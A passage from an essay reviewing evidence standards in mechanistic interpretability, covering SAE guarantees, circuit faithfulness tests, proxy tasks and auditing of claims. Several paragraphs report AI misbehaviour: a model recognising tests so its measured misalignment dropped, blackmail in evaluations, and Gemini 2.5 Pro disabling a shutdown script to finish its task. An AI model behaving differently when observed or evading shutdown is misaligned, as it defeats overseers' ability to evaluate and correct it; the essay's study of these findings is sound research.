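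They count the result as informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met this low standard. Measuring the model's loss directly would give a tighter limit, but it wouldn't test whether the SAE preserves what the model needs for its predictions. This guarantee appeared three months before those of Ladner and Althoff, who describe theirs as the first, to their knowledge, for mechanistic interpretability of large language models.

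The two approaches can rank layers differently. In Llama-3-8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found later layers easier to certify, because the SAE reconstructed them better and the errors grew less before reaching the output. Ladner and Althoff found larger worst-case errors in later layers of every model they verified. The two studies used different models and SAEs, but they also measured different quantities, and a large error in one coordinate may have little effect on the average prediction.

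### Different mechanisms with the same certificate

Hadad and colleagues use a small logic network to explain what makes a circuit minimal, and it also shows that even a perfect match doesn't identify the mechanism. The network has two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six components with XOR (written ⊕):

output = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆

Here v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ is always false. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂. The circuit with only v₁ gives the right output on every input, and so does the circuit with only v₂ and v₄, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The two circuits share no components, and removing any component from either one makes it fail on some inputs. Each circuit still gives the right output when the components outside it take their values from any other input, because those values also cancel. Both would pass with δ = 0 over all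 possible inputs, even though one copies x₂ and the other reconstructs it from two signals that depend on x₁.

A perfect replacement network can be just as ambiguous. In the earlier example with activations in a plane, both sets of directions have δ = 0 but no directions in common. Ladner and Althoff proved a median limit of about 1.9 on the reconstruction error for major paraphrases at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, but their proof gives almost no information about which features an analyst would see. For nearly all of the SAE's 131,072 features, the verifier couldn't determine whether the feature was always active, always inactive or active only sometimes.

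A stable circuit can still rely on a spurious correlation in the data. If nearly all the photographs of crocodiles include water, a component that detects water could be certified as easily as one that detects teeth. Anani and colleagues write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts", but the theorem covers only how consistently the search selects each component. They also warn readers not to treat certified circuits as complete accounts of a model. Their method might even certify circuits in a network with random weights, where some neurons could respond strongly to almost any image. Running it on such networks would show how much of a certified circuit depends on what the model has learned.

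## What a proxy hypothesis can and cannot establish

The certificates of Anani and colleagues prove a claim about how consistently a search selects certain components. A reader would more likely want to know whether those components are how the model recognises crocodiles. The narrow claim is a proxy hypothesis for the broad one, and its value depends on how the two are logically connected.

### How a proxy can be linked to a claim

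Sometimes the broad claim implies the proxy. If 26 heads perform the name task in GPT-2 small, the model should still pick the right names when only those heads work normally. If it doesn't, that counts against the claim. If it does, the claim gains some support, and the amount depends on how easily a false claim would have passed. Suppose that true claims always pass and that false ones pass at a rate f. A claim that had probability p before the test then has probability

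p / (p + (1 − p) f)

after passing it. Starting from 50%, a test that 80% of false claims pass raises the probability only to 56%. A test that 5% of them pass raises it to 95%. Researchers rarely know f, but null models and positive controls give some idea of it.

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the claim, because the prediction usually also depends on an extra assumption, and the failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. Here, the experimenter has to choose what replaces the other heads, and Miller and colleagues moved this circuit's score from below 0% to above 100% by changing such choices.

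In other cases the proxy implies the claim. To show that a head can affect which name the model outputs, a researcher needs only one prompt on which patching that head changes the answer. Failing to find such a prompt would not rule out an effect, since patching might change the answer on an untested prompt. Most claims that one result can establish are that something exists or is possible. Running a model on every input in a finite set also establishes its accuracy on that set. But "these heads perform the task" covers inputs and interventions that nobody has tried, so no practical experiment implies it.

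A proxy hypothesis and the claim it stands in for often tend to be true together, though neither implies the other. For example, a feature whose automated description predicts its activity might be more likely to be something the model learned. But Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks can also score well, so researchers need separate evidence for this link. They could plant known features in some models and measure how often high-scoring descriptions identify them. They would still have to assume that the rate applies to ordinary models, whose features may be much messier.

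### Six circuits and five tests

In 2024, Shi and colleagues derived a set of proxies from what they call the circuit hypothesis, the idea that language models implement their abilities in small subnetworks. They tested six circuits that other researchers had published. Two belonged to tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Two came from small attention-only transformers, one for continuing repeated text (induction) and the other for filling in variable names in Python documentation strings. The last two were the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small.

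An ideal circuit should perform as well as the model, contain everything the task needs, and have no unnecessary edges. Tests of equivalence, independence and minimality check these requirements. Shi and colleagues also added two tests that are easier to pass, which compare the circuit with random circuits.

| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit needs the null to be |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Kept |
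| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Kept |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | Kept |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

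Testing minimality requires irrelevant edges, and none were available, so Shi and colleagues created some by adding a random path to the circuit and assuming that it was useless. They then measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 or 10,000 times per circuit.

| Test | Compiled (two circuits) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
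|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: prompts on which the circuit outscores the model | Not tested | 3%, fail | 24%, fail | 7%, fail | 10%, fail |
| Independence: p-value | 1.000, pass | 0.669, pass | 0.01, fail | < 0.001, fail | 0.01, fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits it beats, as a share of the model | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
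| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against edges from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The caption of the original table for the first three tests reverses the meaning of the ticks and crosses. According to the caption, a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected, but the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, and the indirect-object circuit has a cross with a p-value of 0.01. The text also treats a retained null as a pass. Anyone who trusted the caption would conclude that the two circuits known to be correct failed all three tests.

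Two other entries need correcting. The compiled circuits have ticks for equivalence, although the researchers never ran that test on them. Each compiled circuit scores exactly the same as its model and so never outscores it, which means that the null hypothesis, read literally, is false for a perfect circuit because it doesn't allow for ties. The docstring circuit has a tick for minimality, which matches the main text but is probably a mistake. According to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the irrelevant ones.

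Shi and colleagues consider the induction circuit the closest to the ideal because it passed two of the three strict tests. Yet the full model did at least as well as the circuit on 97% of inputs. They could also delete about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The comparisons with random circuits went better, but they are easier tests. A candidate had to beat 96 of 100 random circuits. The indirect-object circuit did so even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges. But a random 90% will usually leave out some edges of a large circuit, which makes this result less remarkable.

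In the removal test on the two GPT-2 circuits, removing the entire model did less harm than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. This is probably because replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations mixes the two prompts in a way that never normally occurs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

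### Why keeping a null hypothesis proves little

A hypothesis test limits how often researchers reject a true null hypothesis, but not how often they keep a false one. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 6 prompts out of 20. The equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.26, so the circuit passes. If it outscored the model at the same rate on 200 prompts, or 60 times, the p-value would be about 0.002 and it would fail. A researcher could therefore help a poor circuit pass by collecting less data.

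The induction, indirect-object and docstring circuits all had a measured dependence of 0.001, to three decimal places, but only the induction circuit passed the independence test. Its dataset had just 40 sequences, so the difference may have come from the amount or spread of the data. The usual correction for multiple tests also makes the minimality test easier to pass for circuits with more edges, because it requires stronger evidence to call any single edge unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real failure.

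The remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis. The researcher starts by assuming that the circuit's win rate is at least 10 percentage points away from 50%, and declares equivalence only if the data rule this out. Even with an exactly even split, that would take about 75 prompts, so 20 could never be enough.

That would still establish equivalence only in win rates. A circuit that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass no matter how much data was used.

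### How common proxies can pass when the claim is false

A faithfulness score compares outputs, so a circuit can score well using a mechanism the full model doesn't use. The three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found for the name task is probably an example, since it outputs the right name 87% of the time without the heads that detect the repeated name.

"Loss recovered" is based on an average, so it can be high even when a replacement network fails completely on a rare behaviour. Suppose the behaviour matters on one token in 10,000, and the replacement raises the loss there by 10 while leaving every other token unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.001. If removing the layer would raise the average loss by 5, the replacement recovers 99.98% of the loss without reproducing the behaviour.

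Reconstruction loss cannot always distinguish between different sets of features. Joshi and colleagues point out that replacing an autoencoder's encoder r and decoder q with a⁻¹∘r and q∘a, for any invertible map a, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, although the features may be completely different mixtures. Requiring that only a few features be active excludes most of these alternatives, but not necessarily all of them.

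Comparing the decoders of two SAEs doesn't solve this either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) trained SAEs on nine versions of Pythia-70m that differed in their random seeds. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in another version's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine above 0.9. But one version's SAE often reconstructed another version's activations worse than predicting the average activation would. Rotating the activations before applying the SAE restored most of the reconstruction quality.

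McCann argues that the models use the same features in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. But a random rotation should leave the decoders' best matches with a cosine below about 0.2, and the actual matches are higher. They could be higher because all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoders barely moved in training. The evidence that the rotation is uniformly random also relies partly on failing to reject a null hypothesis. A test found no difference from random rotations (p ≈ 1.000), but it would usually find none for a simple reordering of the coordinates either, so McCann had to rule that out separately.

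Automated labels usually describe the inputs that activate a unit, which may reveal little about its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output, both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automated label never mentions the name. A label could therefore predict a neuron's activity perfectly and still miss what the neuron contributes to the output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for a poor label to pass by evaluating neuron descriptions in several ways, including simulating activity and synthesising new inputs, and using random directions as a baseline.

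Success on a practical task can mislead in the same way. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and researchers often judge them by whether the model then does badly on questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested such methods on knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding it might be enough for someone who only needs the model to answer such questions badly in normal use. Someone releasing the model's weights would need the knowledge to be removed, because an attacker could try to bring it back.

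### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, explains that the team was disappointed with its progress and that more capable models now offered better problems to study. They want researchers to choose a "North Star", a real goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then measure progress with a proxy task. Success on a good proxy task would make the researcher more confident of having made progress towards the goal.

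Their main evidence is their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 the team tried to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They didn't know how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would let them do. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data. The prediction was mostly false, which contributed to the team's decision to give SAEs a lower priority.

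Partial understanding of a model has also been useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%, which showed that the 0% was misleading.

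It is harder to be sure that the 8% is the model's real rate and not partly a side effect of the intervention. According to the same post, several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone. No longer mentioning the test is therefore a poor proxy for behaving as the model would outside a test.

Nanda and colleagues warn that proxies can mislead. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the proxy without achieving the goal, and to test on different data. A proxy task can also test a prediction about a mechanism. If one direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model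 comply with harmful requests.

Such predictions work like any other proxy. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The confusion explanation predicts this, so the result supports it. But a model with some tendency to avoid shutdown and a stronger tendency to follow explicit orders might have complied too.

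Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task generalises only under causal assumptions, which researchers should state. The proxy task has to rule out alternative explanations of the model's internals that would succeed on it but fail at the real goal. Otherwise, researchers can't tell when a method will stop working. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. This uncertainty may be acceptable in exploratory work, but they argue that safety-critical uses require knowing why a method works.

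Nanda and colleagues cite the poor performance of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data to show that a proxy task can expose a wrong assumption. Joshi and colleagues cite the same result but argue that it was predictable, because the training data didn't determine which features would generalise. These views are compatible. Testing on different data covers only the data researchers have, and they can't yet test future models. A causal guarantee could cover more, but only if researchers can check its conditions, such as whether two concepts vary separately in the training data. For a large language model, checking them may be as hard as the original problem.

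Another objection is that demanding a path to impact discourages basic science. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised it, arguing that scientists could rarely have predicted the use of their most important discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps. The post allows exploration, as long as researchers set a time limit and eventually test their insights on something concrete.

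Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models completely, but now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their text. Another is that the team needs to find what caused real incidents of misbehaviour.

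That second kind of work still depends on mechanistic claims. An investigator who reports why a model attacked a real computer system is making a causal claim, and no benchmark score can show that it is right. The closest substitute is to rerun the case with the suspected cause removed, but even that result can be misleading if the change has side effects.

Some researchers remain more ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are already understandable building blocks, and that researchers moved too quickly to training second networks with ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of some improved image models are easily interpretable. This result is encouraging, but calling a neuron "easily interpretable"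 is partly a judgement about labels, and a clear label can leave out what the neuron does.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

If researchers choose a threshold after seeing the results, they can pick one that their claim passes. In a May 2026 study, McCann tried to prevent this by fixing four thresholds before the analysis. McCann tested a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets of three types, then repeated the tests on four models trained from other seeds, after aligning their internal coordinates with those of the first model.

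| Test | Threshold | First model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: divergence from the right answers | < 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190 |
| Weights: largest mean squared error | < 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Patching: correlation of predicted and measured effects | > 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Ablation: correlation of predicted and measured effects | > 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

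The first model passed three of the four tests, but McCann calls all three passes trivial. The interpretation was the trained model itself, slightly rewritten and with its parts labeled, so the weights test compared the model with itself. The two effects tests used integrated gradients to predict the effect of removing a component. Here the prediction is mathematically guaranteed to match the measured effect, apart from a small numerical error.

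The original plan had specified a different predictor, attribution patching. Its correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 in five models, so it would have failed in all of them. The replacement was a reasonable way to calculate effects, but it made the test impossible to fail, which shows that fixing a threshold in advance achieves little if the calculation can still change.

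Only the behaviour test could have failed on the first model, and it did, by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported this as a near miss and kept the threshold. The test is sensitive to obvious damage, since a decoy with a deliberately impaired output scored almost 1,000 times worse. But it measures only whether the model gives the right answers, so a network with a completely different algorithm could pass. The tests on the other models are more informative about mechanism. Those models did the task about equally well, but the first model's component effects predicted theirs poorly. (The patching and ablation tests were the same measurement there, so they count as one failure.)

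A useful plan would therefore fix the predictor, the data, the interpretation and the threshold, and confirm that a wrong explanation would fail. Chen and colleagues registered a test of "rewiring" that could fail, and its result went against their own description. The threshold doesn't have to be a round number. Shi and colleagues set the threshold for their minimality test using the measured effects of edges presumed irrelevant, so it adapts to each model and task.

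### Auditing claims

Peer reviewers didn't catch the reversed caption, and the correction is too small to publish as its own paper. Lan and colleagues propose a permanent public platform for such corrections, where researchers could also post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time. Experts would gradually turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record the assumptions, experiments and other claims that each claim depends on.

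Lan and colleagues suggest simple guidelines, for example that researchers report results on random samples as well as chosen examples, run the method on a null baseline, follow a correlation with an intervention, and try several sets of altered prompts when patching. They cite as precedents the minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments in biology and a system for grading medical evidence.

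The tracking system seems the most valuable part. McCann's study might have passed a checklist, since it had a decoy and thresholds fixed in advance. Tracing each result to its source would show immediately that all three of the first model's passes came from comparing a model with itself or from a mathematical identity. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and present their guidelines as aids to judgement.

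Nobody has yet shown that such audits would be consistent. The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence for them. Annotators also rated their confidence in each judgement, and these ratings agreed little better than chance. Auditors would probably need much more explicitly worded claims to reach the same verdict.

### Rewriting a claim

"These 26 attention heads perform indirect object identification" is a good candidate for rewriting, because so many researchers have tested it. The original experiment provides the model, the inputs and the intervention. The uncertainty is harder to state. Sampling error is small with thousands of sentences, but they all come from 15 templates, and the score could vary much more between templates than within them. Resampling whole templates would give a better idea of what to expect from a new one. The score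 also depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model, and Mahale's grid of analyses produced conflicting descriptions of where the behaviour is located. A more careful version would be:

In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads preserve 87% of the average logit difference between the right and wrong names (3.10 out of 3.56) on sentences from 15 templates. This test replaces the outputs of all other heads with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and lets the MLP layers run normally. Other reasonable ways of removing the rest of the model give scores from below 0% to above 100%, and how much the score would vary on new templates is unknown. In a separate test with different replacement values, the circuit outscored the full model on only 24% of prompts. These results do not establish whether the heads are the only mechanism for the task, what the MLP layers contribute,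 or whether the heads do the same job in ordinary text or in other models.
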